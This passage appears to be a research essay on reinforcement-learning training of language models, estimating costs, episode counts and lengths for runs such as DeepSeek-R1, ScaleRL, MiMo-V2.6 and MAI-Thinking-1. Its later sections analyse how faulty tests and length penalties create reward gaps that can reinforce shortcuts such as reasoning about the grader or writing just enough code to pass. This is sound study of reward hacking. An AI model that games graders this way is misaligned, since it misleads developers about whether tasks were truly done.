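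Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, cost around $6 million at a typical cloud price of $2 per GPU-hour. The same rate gives about $15 million for MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

| | Pro | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used per token | 42 billion | 15 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 30 trillion | 48 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Pretraining cost at Epoch's rate | $15 million | $8.6 million |
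| RL cost, as reported | $2.6 million | $0.9 million |
| RL as a share of pretraining | About 17% | About 10% |

The weakest assumption is that Xiaomi paid the same price per operation as DeepSeek. The Pro version's share would be 34 per cent if Xiaomi paid half as much and 9 per cent if it paid twice as much. Rounding also matters a little, as Erdil's more exact figures for V3 ($5.3 million for 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) give 21 per cent for Pro and 13 per cent for Flash.

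The estimate leaves out mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL in which Xiaomi trained the models on code, long documents and records of agents at work. It also leaves out the separate training of the parts that process images and sound, and the extra computation that long texts require. Including these would increase pretraining compute and reduce RL's share, so the 17 per cent figure for the Pro version is more likely to be too high than too low.

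The most consistent series available compares costs with costs. The share was about 5 per cent for R1 in January 2025, over 10 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025 (for all post-training) and about 17 per cent for MiMo-V2.6-Pro in October 2026. This suggests that the share roughly tripled in 21 months and is still well short of parity, but three models from two companies are weak evidence of a trend.

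### Shares above 100 per cent

Cursor's shares are far higher, but they are measured against a base model's pretraining, and Cursor hasn't disclosed the size of Composer 1.5's base model. If that base model cost about as much to pretrain as DeepSeek-V3, a little over $5 million of RL would exceed 100 per cent. The same sum would be about 2 per cent of Grok 4's pretraining cost, if pretraining accounted for half of Epoch's $490 million estimate for that model.

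Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article on a marketing blog, uses Composer 1.5 as its leading evidence that post-training compute now exceeds pretraining "at frontier labs". It also cites DeepSeek-R1, though R1's share was only about 5 per cent. A company with an expensive base model would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on RL to reach parity. Cursor's disclosure about Composer 1.5 shows that a developer can put such a large share of its effort into RL and get a useful product, but not that the largest developers have done so.

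The smaller companies that publish figures also spend far less on compute than the largest AI companies. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a single year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A company with little compute has a strong reason to build on someone else's pretraining, which raises its RL share. It may also imitate other companies' models instead of running its own RL, which lowers that share.

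Statements about a company's total spending on RL can mislead for another reason, because most research and development compute goes to experiments, data generation and models that are never released. The highest share for final training runs that Denain and Wu estimated was MiniMax's, at 23 per cent. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's final-run compute. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12 per cent, close to those of OpenAI and Z.ai.

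RL requires many experiments. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how RL scales, including 100,000 for their largest single run. A company could truthfully say that most of its research compute goes to RL even if its released model used less compute for RL than for pretraining. The experiments help to choose the method and the tasks, but a reward gap in an abandoned run doesn't directly affect the released model's weights.

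### How fast RL can still grow

RL compute could grow tenfold every few months only because it started so small. A company can keep up that rate for a while by moving chips to RL from other work. But, as Epoch AI argued, it can't do so once RL approaches the size of the largest training runs, whose compute grows about fourfold a year.

Epoch's expected date of 2026 relied partly on R1 as a guide to the size of frontier RL. If frontier RL started a hundred times lower in FLOP, it would need two more tenfold increases to catch up, which would take another six to ten months. In chip time, Erdil's figure was only about five times too high, so the delay would be two to four months. The shorter delay is probably the better guide to when growth must slow, because companies have to buy or rent chip time.

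Fourfold annual growth in compute is still fast. Each year, it would allow four times as many episodes of the same length on the same model, or the same number at four times the length. Epoch also noted that developers may have to run many parallel experiments to find suitable problems and graders. If that overhead persists, less of the added compute will go to the final run.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused RL training for a time in 2026, but these pauses matter little to the long-run trend. At fourfold growth a year, RL compute rises by about 12 per cent a month, so a one-month pause would set it back by about a month.

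### What more RL buys

Developers will scale RL further only if the gains justify the compute, and Ord argues that the gains are small relative to the compute. OpenAI's announcement of o1 graphed AIME scores against compute for both RL and longer thinking when answering. A hundredfold increase in compute for thinking raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, but the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The RL line is about half as steep, so going from 20 to 80 per cent would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

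Ord compares this with pretraining, where each model from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. By two published estimates, matching the gain from one of those steps with longer thinking takes about a thousandfold increase in thinking, or three factors of ten. RL needs twice as many factors of ten, or a millionfold increase in compute. Ord thinks RL compute has already grown by about that much without more than doubling the total cost of training, because it started from almost nothing. From parity, where RL is half of the total cost, another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about 500,000. In October 2025 he expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5.

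Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the evidence is too thin for such numbers. Ord read his slopes from a handful of points on graphs whose compute axes had no values. The slope also depends heavily on the algorithm. Khatri and colleagues found that their RL recipe improved more than twice as steeply with compute as GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, though their experiments were much smaller in scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny part of the budget.

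Epoch largely accepts Ord's other main point, that RL helps mostly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, which add to the cost of every use. But it expects the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability to keep falling, by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models that have learned from larger ones, and that the trend could slow.

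The reply seriously weakens the case for the figure of a million. If a better algorithm doubled the slope of Ord's RL line, the millionfold increase would become a thousandfold one. But Ord's broader point still holds, because even a thousandfold increase, starting from parity, would take about five years at fourfold growth a year.

Longer episodes may also explain part of the shallow slope. A graph in *DeepSeek-R1* shows the average response getting steadily longer during training. If response length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times more compute allows only ten times more steps. The score would then rise half as steeply against compute, even if the model learned just as much from each step.

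A straight line is a doubtful guide over such distances in any case. Khatri and colleagues found that a curve which levels off fits RL better:

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here R_C is the share of problems the model solves after an amount of compute C, R₀ is the share it solved at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B = 1, ten times C_mid yields 91 per cent of the gain, and a hundred times yields 99 per cent. The curve assumes a fixed model, method and set of problems. Changing the method can raise the ceiling. For example, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

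To keep improving their models, developers therefore have to change something besides the amount of compute, for instance by adding new kinds of task. If they run the same tasks for longer, the model has less and less to gain from solving the sound ones better. The reward available from faulty tests then makes up a growing share of the remaining gain, even if Δ stays at 0.02.

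## How many episodes a training run contains

A reward gap is an amount per episode, so its effect depends on how many episodes a model goes through. The count is a product of three numbers:

$$\text{episodes} = \text{training steps} \times \text{prompts per step} \times \text{episodes per prompt}$$

Few developers publish all three. Those who do have run anything from tens of thousands of episodes to several million.

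### The published counts

Phi-4-reasoning had the smallest run, with 46,080 episodes. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had about 5.3 million, more than a hundred times as many. The last RL stage of the released R1 comes to about 870,000 episodes if DeepSeek kept R1-Zero's batch of 32 questions with 16 attempts each.

The longest run by Khatri and colleagues was similar in size to R1-Zero's. They used their ScaleRL recipe to train a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems for 7,400 steps. Their default batch has 48 problems with 16 attempts each, or 768 episodes per step and 5.7 million in all. They also tested batches 2.5 times as large. If the longest run used one of those, the total would be about 14 million. They describe the run as 3.5 times larger than ProRL, an earlier prolonged RL project, which suggests that ProRL had around 2,100 steps.

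Xiaomi used far fewer steps, but each was much larger. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, every step has 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts each, or 25,088 episodes, which is more than half the number in Phi-4-reasoning's entire run. Xiaomi stopped after 30 steps, for a total of 752,640 episodes. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) gives about 750,000 for "the two models", Pro and Flash, but by this arithmetic that must be the figure for each model.

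Microsoft has also run much more RL since Phi-4-reasoning. The Microsoft AI Team's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model that a separate group at the company built from scratch. Each training batch has 7,040 sequences, some of which contain several short episodes joined end to end, and at most 12,000 episodes. Microsoft says only that its runs lasted "thousands of steps", but even 2,000 steps would use 14 to 24 million episodes. It also used this recipe to train three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety.

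| Run | Steps | Prompts per step | Episodes per prompt | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90 | 64 | 8 | 46,080 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 | 32 | 16 | 5.3 million |
| DeepSeek-R1, last RL stage | 1,700 | 32, if unchanged | 16, if unchanged | About 870,000 |
| ScaleRL, 8B model | 7,400 | 48 by default | 16 | 5.7 million at the default batch |
| ScaleRL, Scout model | 7,100 | 48 by default | 16 | 5.5 million at the default batch |
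| MAI-Thinking-1, per specialist | "Thousands" | About 55 to 94 | 128 | 7 to 12 million per thousand steps |
| MiMo-V2.6, Pro and Flash | 30 | 1,568 | 16 | 752,640 each |

The number of steps alone is a poor guide to the number of episodes. MiMo-V2.6 had a third as many steps as Phi-4-reasoning but sixteen times as many episodes.

Some of these episodes did not directly shape a released model. Microsoft combined its three specialists by fine-tuning a single model on their saved attempts, then gave that model a final round of what it calls lightweight RL. It also restarted some runs, for instance after a training failure, by fine-tuning an earlier version of the model on around a million successful attempts. A shortcut learned before a restart could carry over only if those attempts contained it, and Microsoft notes that it can filter out attempts that exploit the grader.

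### Episodes and distinct tasks

A training run can reach millions of episodes with far fewer tasks by repeating them. Khatri and colleagues used a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems and kept 1,000 of them for testing. At the default batch size, their longest run drew problems 355,200 times, or nearly seven passes over the training set. With multiple attempts per draw, that came to about 109 attempts at the average problem. Their recipe also stops drawing problems that the model already solves reliably, so harder problems get more attempts. So do problems with a wrong answer key, because correct solutions to them are always marked wrong.

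Repetition may affect what a model learns from faulty graders. If 2 per cent of these problems had wrong answer keys, the model would attempt each of about 1,040 faulty problems a hundred times or more. It could memorise each accepted wrong answer without learning anything general about how graders fail. If it attempted each faulty problem only once, memorised answers would be useless, and only a method that worked across many flawed tasks would earn extra reward. A large and varied set of tasks could therefore favour the general habit of reasoning about the grader, even with the same Δ. No published run tests this directly.

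Microsoft had far more problems to draw on, with over 5 million in its science and mathematics set, including more than 550,000 in the hardest portion. With 128 attempts per problem, a batch holds at most 94 problems, so training on the whole set once would take over 50,000 steps. A run of a few thousand steps would train on only a small part of the set, although the model also attempts many problems that the software then discards.

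The average problem gets about 109 attempts under ScaleRL and 128 under Microsoft's recipe. ScaleRL makes them in groups of 16 over about seven visits, and the model changes between visits. Microsoft's model makes all 128 in one group. If a shortcut turns up once in a thousand attempts, the chance that a group contains it is 1.6 per cent for a group of 16 and 12 per cent for a group of 128.

Tasks for coding agents are harder to produce because each needs a working copy of a software project and tests to check the result. Microsoft started with 102 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to code on GitHub. About 4.87 million met its first criteria, which included a link to a report of the problem being fixed. Microsoft then had to build and test an environment for each one, and rejected environments that didn't work or gave inconsistent results.

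MiMo-V2.6's 30 training steps used 47,040 prompts, so it trained on at most that many distinct tasks. Xiaomi hasn't said how many prompts were repeats, but it does give the mix of tasks, from which one can estimate the number of episodes of each kind.

| Kind of task | Share | Prompts | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 68% | 32,000 | 512,000 |
| Visual design | 13% | 6,100 | 98,000 |
| General tool use | 12% | 5,600 | 90,000 |
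| Cybersecurity | 4% | 1,900 | 30,000 |
| Context following | 3% | 1,400 | 23,000 |

A flaw in only the cybersecurity grader could therefore affect at most about 30,000 episodes, fewer than in Phi-4-reasoning's whole run, while a weakness in how Xiaomi tests code could affect half a million.

### Episodes and weight updates

R1-Zero had seven times as many episodes as MiMo-V2.6 but almost 350 times as many training steps. This difference affects how regularly a small reward gap influences training. Suppose again that 2 per cent of tasks have faulty tests. A batch of 32 prompts, like R1-Zero's, contains no faulty task about half the time, and the gap has no influence on those steps. A batch of 1,568 prompts, like MiMo-V2.6's, contains about 31 faulty tasks on average, so practically every update includes some.

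For a given number of episodes, a larger batch therefore gives a steadier measure of which behaviour gets more reward, but leaves fewer updates to act on it. How far each update moves the model depends on other settings, mainly the learning rate and the optimiser (the rule that turns the gradient into a change in the weights). Xiaomi's learning rate for MiMo-V2.6 is three times Microsoft's, but the two companies use different optimisers, so MiMo-V2.6 didn't necessarily move three times as far per update. The number of episodes limits how much evidence about the grader a run can contain, but a run with ten times the episodes won't necessarily shift the model ten times as far.

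Developers can also make several updates from one set of episodes. In one setup Khatri and colleagues tested, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 384 problems. The software then splits these 6,144 episodes into eight parts and updates the weights after each part. By the later updates, the weights differ slightly from those that generated the episodes.

Long episodes make this mismatch hard to avoid, because waiting for the slowest one to finish would leave most of the chips idle. Microsoft runs generation and training at the same time and discards any episode generated by a version of the model more than 40 updates old. Xiaomi interrupts unfinished episodes once it has enough finished episodes for a batch and resumes them after the update, so several versions of the model may generate parts of the same episode.

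### Episodes that carry a signal

The totals in the table don't all count the same thing. Xiaomi's total of 752,640 includes only the episodes that the model learned from. The model generated more than that, because Xiaomi discards groups without a signal and keeps sampling until the batch is full. If half of all groups had qualified, for example, it would have generated about 1.5 million episodes. Erdil's method of estimating compute starts from every episode a model generates, including those in groups that have no effect.

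ScaleRL also removes groups in which every episode has the same score, so fewer than 5.7 million episodes may have contributed to its longest run. Microsoft filters more strictly. Its model first makes 16 attempts at a problem and continues to 128 only if between 5 and 80 per cent of those succeed. Microsoft then keeps the group only if between 10 and 80 per cent of all 128 attempts succeed.

The number of episodes also determines whether a rare shortcut turns up at all. Suppose that 2 per cent of tasks are faulty, and that on those tasks the untrained model tries the shortcut once in a thousand attempts. The expected numbers, before any learning, would be:

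| Size of run | Attempts at faulty tasks | Expected uses of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 920 | 0.9 |
| MiMo-V2.6 | 15,000 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 106,000 | 106 |

A run of Phi-4-reasoning's size would have about a 40 per cent chance of never producing the shortcut, so a model could finish training unaffected by the gap. In a run as large as R1-Zero's, the shortcut would almost certainly appear, and each appearance would make the next somewhat more likely. As the number of episodes grows, RL can therefore reinforce rare shortcuts that runs with fewer episodes would usually miss.

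Microsoft's filter would greatly weaken this effect. If honest solutions always fail a faulty test, the filter would keep the group only if at least 13 of the 128 attempts used the shortcut, which is almost impossible when one attempt in a thousand uses it. The shortcut would first have to become much more common in some other way, such as through similar tasks on which honest solutions sometimes pass.

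### More episodes or longer ones

The number of episodes is one of three factors in an RL budget:

$$\text{compute} \approx \text{episodes} \times \text{tokens per episode} \times \text{cost per token}$$

The chip time needed per token depends on the model's size and on how efficiently the chips run. If the total is in dollars, the calculation also depends on the price of the chips and on whether the total includes grading.

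R1-Zero and MiMo-V2.6-Pro are useful to compare because they use similar numbers of weights per token, 37 billion and 42 billion. Xiaomi reports 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens per step for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, or roughly 128,000 per episode at the midpoint. R1-Zero's average is less certain, so the table uses a range of 4,000 to 10,000 tokens per episode.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
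| Episodes | 5.3 million | 0.75 million | One-seventh |
| Tokens per episode | 4,000 to 10,000 | About 128,000 | 13 to 32 times |
| Cost per million tokens | $3.80 to $9.50 | About $27 | 3 to 7 times |
| Total cost | $202,000 | $2.62 million | 13 times |

Xiaomi spent thirteen times as much as DeepSeek but ran a seventh as many episodes, because its episodes were longer and each token cost more. Differences in model size explain little of the higher cost per token. Grading accounts for part of it, and much of the rest probably comes from processing very long texts and waiting for tools to run.

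Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's large-model team, said that the company's run was probably the largest single RL run in the open-source world, according to *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The run cost more than R1-Zero's and used more tokens, about 96 billion against 21 to 53 billion, but it had far fewer episodes.

The same pattern may have held within Xiaomi's run. According to 世界新聞網's *每小時成本超3萬美元 小米MiMo羅福莉直播大模型訓練過程*, the run's public training page showed about 2 billion tokens per step early in training. If that page counted tokens in the same way as the final report, the later rise to as many as 3.7 billion came entirely from longer episodes, because every step had 25,088 episodes.

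Other developers have run more episodes. ScaleRL's longest run had over a hundred times as many as Phi-4-reasoning's, with each response limited to about 14,000 tokens. Microsoft increased both the number and length of episodes for MAI-Thinking-1, which had at least 7,040 episodes per step and a maximum length that rose in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. For Cursor's Composer 1.5, the public record includes only the twentyfold increase in RL, which could have come from more episodes or longer ones.

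The largest companies may use tens of millions of agent-length episodes in a single training run. RL for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost about $3.50 per episode, compared with about 4 cents for R1-Zero. At Xiaomi's price, 5.3 million episodes would cost $18.5 million, which is a small sum for the largest developers. If RL made up half of Epoch's cost estimate for Grok 4, it cost $245 million, which would pay for about 70 million episodes at that price. xAI's actual number could be far from this, since its model and episodes may have been quite different from Xiaomi's.

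## How long episodes have become

The length of an episode can be measured in tokens, turns, tool calls, or hours. A turn is one message from the model. A tool call is a request in that message to run something outside the model, such as a file search or a set of tests. An episode can be short in tokens but long in time, because a model needs only a few dozen tokens to start a test suite but may then wait ten minutes for the result. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor's model learned to make several tool calls at once, which reduces the number of turns and the waiting time but not the number of calls.

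### Tokens

In early 2025 the typical published RL task was a maths problem, and an episode consisted of the model's reasoning and its answer. Epoch estimated from Microsoft's graph that Phi-4-reasoning averaged about 10,000 tokens in April. Ord arrived at a similar figure in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). DeepSeek-R1's reasoning could run to 32,000 tokens. On AIME problems, its first version used about 12,000 and the May 2025 update about 23,000. These figures come from finished models answering questions, so they are only weak evidence of episode length in training. The major labs don't usually publish the length of their episodes, so Ord took "more than 10,000" tokens as a reasonable guess for models of o1's generation.

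Khatri and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens per episode in most of their ScaleRL experiments, with 2,048 for the prompt, 12,288 for thinking and 2,048 for the solution. They also tested a thinking limit of 32,768 tokens. The average episode may have been much shorter than these limits.

Xiaomi reports that episodes for *MiMo-V2.6* averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, depending on the training step, with contexts of up to a million tokens. A context is the text that a model can take into account at once. One episode can have several contexts, for instance when the model hands part of a task to a sub-agent.

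| Training run | Date | Tokens per episode | What the figure covers | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Apr 2025 | About 10,000 | Average response, estimated from a graph | Mathematics |
| ScaleRL | Oct 2025 | 12,288, extended to 32,768 | Limit on thinking alone | Mainly mathematics |
| MiMo-V2.6 | Oct 2026 | 110,000 to 150,000 | Average "training tokens" | Mainly coding, with tools |

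Taken at face value, the averages grew 11 to 15 times in 18 months. But "training tokens" could mean everything in an episode's transcript, including the prompt and tool output, or only what the model wrote. These two counts differ greatly in agent work. In the fine-tuning data that Xiaomi generated with MiMo for a smaller model, only 27.2 billion of the 77.4 billion tokens counted towards the training objective. The rest were presumably mostly prompts and tool output. If the RL episodes had the same proportions and Xiaomi counted everything, the model wrote about 40,000 to 50,000 tokens per episode, which is four or five times Phi-4-reasoning's average.

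Part of the growth also comes from developers choosing a different kind of task. A coding agent, for example, has to read files before it can do anything else. Even within Xiaomi's run, the average number of tokens the model generated varied by a factor of 90 across the 25 sources of tasks.

Ord expected much longer episodes at the frontier. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, counting both input and output, on tasks it could complete about half the time. Ord guessed that around 1 million of these were output, and concluded that a lab training on such tasks would need episodes of more than a million output tokens. A year later, Xiaomi's episodes averaged well below a million.

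Some of the difference may come from how people count input tokens. Suppose an agent takes 100 turns and each adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript. The finished transcript has 100,000 tokens, but the model rereads the whole history at every turn, so it processes about 5 million input tokens in total. A session with a budget of millions of tokens may therefore have a transcript no longer than one of Xiaomi's episodes.

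### Turns and hours

Companies publish fewer figures for turns. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the KwaiKAT Team at the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes RL experiments on agent tasks of about 200 turns. The team's synthetic examples of tool use averaged 15 tool calls, and the longest had over 100 steps, but these were examples for the model to imitate, not RL episodes. Cursor says its agent might make hundreds of tool calls on a long task. None of these numbers is an average for a whole RL run.

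Elapsed time is even harder to determine. Xiaomi found that the average time per episode differed by a factor of 66 between its sources of tasks. The cost of the run, which 世界新聞網 put at more than $30,000 an hour, gives a rough upper limit on how long an episode could take. At that rate, $2.6 million pays for at most 87 hours of training for the Pro version, or just under three hours per step. If the hourly cost covered both Pro and Flash, the limit is closer to four hours per step. Xiaomi lets an episode fall at most four updates behind the current model, so one that took longer than about 12 to 16 hours would be too old to use. The average episode could be far shorter.

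### What made long episodes possible

To avoid leaving chips idle while the slowest episodes finish, developers run generation and training in parallel on separate chips. Khatri and colleagues compared two ways to do this. The older method makes several updates from one large set of episodes. In the other, called PipelineRL, the generating chips never stop. After each update, the training chips send them the new weights, which the model uses to continue its half-written episodes. The training chips pause only if they get too many steps ahead, and a limit of eight worked best. Both methods levelled off at about the same score, but PipelineRL reached it with less compute because the chips spent less time idle.

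Xiaomi's method of interrupting unfinished episodes and resuming them after the update requires extra computation that grows with episode length. The software stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new one. These results depend on the weights, so an update makes them out of date. Xiaomi recomputes them when it resumes an episode, which can mean processing 100,000 tokens again. PipelineRL keeps the old results, which leaves a slight mismatch with the new weights.

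The basic update formula assumes that the current model generated the whole episode, which often isn't true with either method. To correct for this, Xiaomi multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current weights to its probability when it was generated. It drops the token if the ratio falls outside a range that is initially 0.2 to 5.

Parallel generation also favours short episodes, because they finish first. Just after a start or restart, the first batch would contain too many of them, even if every kind of task had its planned share. Xiaomi fills the gaps in that batch with stored episodes from the slower sources. Later, it runs more attempts at the slow tasks in parallel so that they keep up. Without such measures, a model could train mainly on short tasks even if its training set included long ones.

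A long task can also outgrow the model's context. When Cursor trained Composer 1.5, it prompted the model to write a summary whenever the context ran out, and the model continued from that summary. On hard tasks this could happen several times in one episode. Cursor used the same technique for Composer 2 and applied the final reward to every token the model wrote in the episode, including the summaries. Training therefore reinforces summaries that keep the details the model needs to succeed and discourages those that lose them. Cursor found that this technique led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than summarising with a separate prompt.

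As noted earlier, thinking about the grader adds little to a long episode if the model needs to do it only once. But when a summary replaces the earlier context, the model has to work out its conclusion about the grader again unless the summary includes it, in which case anyone who reads the transcript can see it.

Long episodes also need an environment that keeps working. About 16 per cent of KwaiKAT's early episodes had at least one failure of the sandbox (the isolated computer in which the agent works). In the worst cases, one failure left the agent with empty tool results for about the next 40 steps. Fixing these faults brought the rate below 2 per cent and made training collapses about ten times rarer. Cursor saves snapshots of the whole working environment during an episode, so the agent doesn't have to start again after a crash.

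### Why developers want them

Users give coding agents larger jobs than the standard benchmarks contain. The median task in Cursor's own benchmark, which comes from its engineers' real sessions, requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. Cursor wants its training to resemble users' real work as closely as possible, and it plans to extend its models to tasks that would take a person hours. An agent trained only on short tasks has little chance to learn how to recover from a mistake it made fifty steps earlier.

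Developers also run out of useful short tasks as the model learns to solve them every time. It then needs harder tasks, which usually take longer in software engineering. Later in Composer 2's training, Cursor chose more of the tasks on which the model had used many turns and thinking tokens.

Long episodes, however, provide little information per token. Ord points out that a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and only when success and failure are equally likely. An episode of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, and one of a million tokens at most a hundredth of that, while he puts pretraining at around 3 bits per token. He adds that scores for partial success could carry more, and that a bit about whether a task succeeded may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a hasty online comment. Lengthening episodes also reduces the number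 that can be run on a fixed budget.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, expresses what a finished model can do in hours of human work. It does not give the length of a training episode, though the two are easily confused. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describes the 50 per cent horizon as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon may complete a task that takes humans 12 hours in one hour, and its developer may have trained it only on much shorter tasks.

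*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates as it tests new models, lists a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, added in May, has a horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using at the time.

METR has since extended the tasks, and it published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that depend on judgement. Models did worse on the judgement tasks than on coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of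 them useful. Tasks that depend on judgement are also hard to train on because no program can check the result, so a shortage of reliable graders may limit episode length before hardware does.

The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 12-hour horizon could then be anything from 5 to 28 hours. Fithian also found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

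Progress on METR's tasks may also overstate progress in ordinary work. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on tasks inside the company. The length of the internal tasks that models could complete at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict.

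At METR's earlier rate of one doubling every four months, horizons would grow more than twentyfold in 18 months, somewhat faster than published episode lengths have grown. The comparison is weak because there are so few published lengths and they come from such different tasks. Still, a horizon can grow without longer episodes if the model learns to get more done with each token.

### Pressure to keep episodes short

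Unless developers intervene, RL tends to make episodes longer, which raises costs and can destabilise training. The most direct remedy is to stop the model at a limit. In ScaleRL, when the reasoning reaches its limit, the software inserts a phrase that ends the thinking, and the model has to give its final answer. Developers also have to decide what to do with episodes that exceed the overall limit. Cursor keeps them in the update. Some developers leave them out, but then the model isn't penalised for running over, and one group that Cursor cites found that outputs grew too quickly as a result.

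It also subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here x is a weighted sum of the tokens, tool calls and turns in the episode, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Each additional unit of x adds a penalty of (1 + kx)^(−q), which shrinks as the episode gets longer. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the penalty is 1 for the first unit and about 0.1 for the hundredth. This strongly encourages the model to finish easy requests quickly but leaves it room to keep working on hard ones.

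Xiaomi compares each successful episode with the other successful attempts at the same task. It takes a chosen percentile of their lengths as the reference length ℓ*, and reduces the reward R of an episode with length ℓ as follows:

$$\tilde R = R - X\left[\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\ell/\ell^{*}-1-\delta}{s-\delta},\,0,\,1\right)\right]^{\gamma}$$

The clip function keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. The deduction starts when the episode is longer than the reference by a share δ and reaches its maximum, X, when the excess reaches a share s. γ controls how gradually the deduction rises. Failed episodes have no deduction, and the penalty applies only to tasks where enough attempts succeed, so the model can still explore on difficult ones.

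A length penalty can itself create a reward gap, in either direction. Suppose that X = 0.2, δ = 0, s = 1 and γ = 1. A successful episode in which the model writes 100,000 tokens, exactly the reference length, would lose 0.0002 if the model added a hundred tokens of thought about the grader. This penalizes reward-seeking, but the loss is only a hundredth of the Δ of 0.02 in the earlier example. Shortcuts can have the opposite effect, because a model that writes just enough code to pass the tests may finish sooner than one that does the job properly. It could then score higher even on tasks whose tests contain no error. Under Cursor's formula it would gain from the first shortcut, whereas under Xiaomi's, careful solutions lose reward only once short ones are common enough to lower the reference length.

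Xiaomi's grading also rewards economical work. On most of its coding tasks, the AI agent compares the attempts in a group and moves some of the advantage from the poorer successful solutions to the better ones, judging them partly by how small and precise their changes are. Xiaomi tested this on the Flash version, using only coding tasks. Without the comparison, turns and tokens grew rapidly, more episodes hit the length limit, and gains in the pass rate were hard to sustain. With it, the number of turns stayed roughly constant, tokens grew slowly, and the pass rate was still rising at step 52.

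Episodes still got longer. In the main run, the models' token use on benchmarks generally rose with their scores. Late in Flash's training, the longer episodes filled the memory of the machines that prepared the batches, and the run crashed.

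## How a small reward gap accumulates over many episodes

Faulty tests can create a reward gap of 0.02 per episode, and a length penalty can create one of 0.0002. Whether either gap changes a language model depends on how far each update moves the model, how many updates there are, and how much the rewards vary by chance. A simplified model with only two behaviours lets us calculate how these factors combine. Its results follow from stated assumptions, not from measurements of a real training run.

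### Two behaviours and one gap

Suppose a language model shows some behaviour S, such as thinking about the grader before writing any code, with probability p in each episode. Episodes without S get an average reward of r₀, and episodes with S get Δ more on average. The average reward over all episodes is then r₀ + pΔ. Subtracting this from the reward gives an average advantage of (1 − p)Δ for episodes with S and −pΔ for episodes without it.

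*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same set-up to explain why RL improves reasoning when the grader checks only the final answer. The two behaviours are sound reasoning, which reaches the right answer with probability α, and unsound reasoning, which reaches it with probability β. If α is larger than β, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage, proportional to (1 − p)(α − β), so training makes it more common.

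The argument applies to any behaviour that earns more reward, including behaviour the developer doesn't want. Wen and colleagues concede that unsound reasoning may in some cases reach accepted answers more often than sound reasoning does, and that training would then reinforce the unsound reasoning. A shortcut that passes a faulty test is one example.

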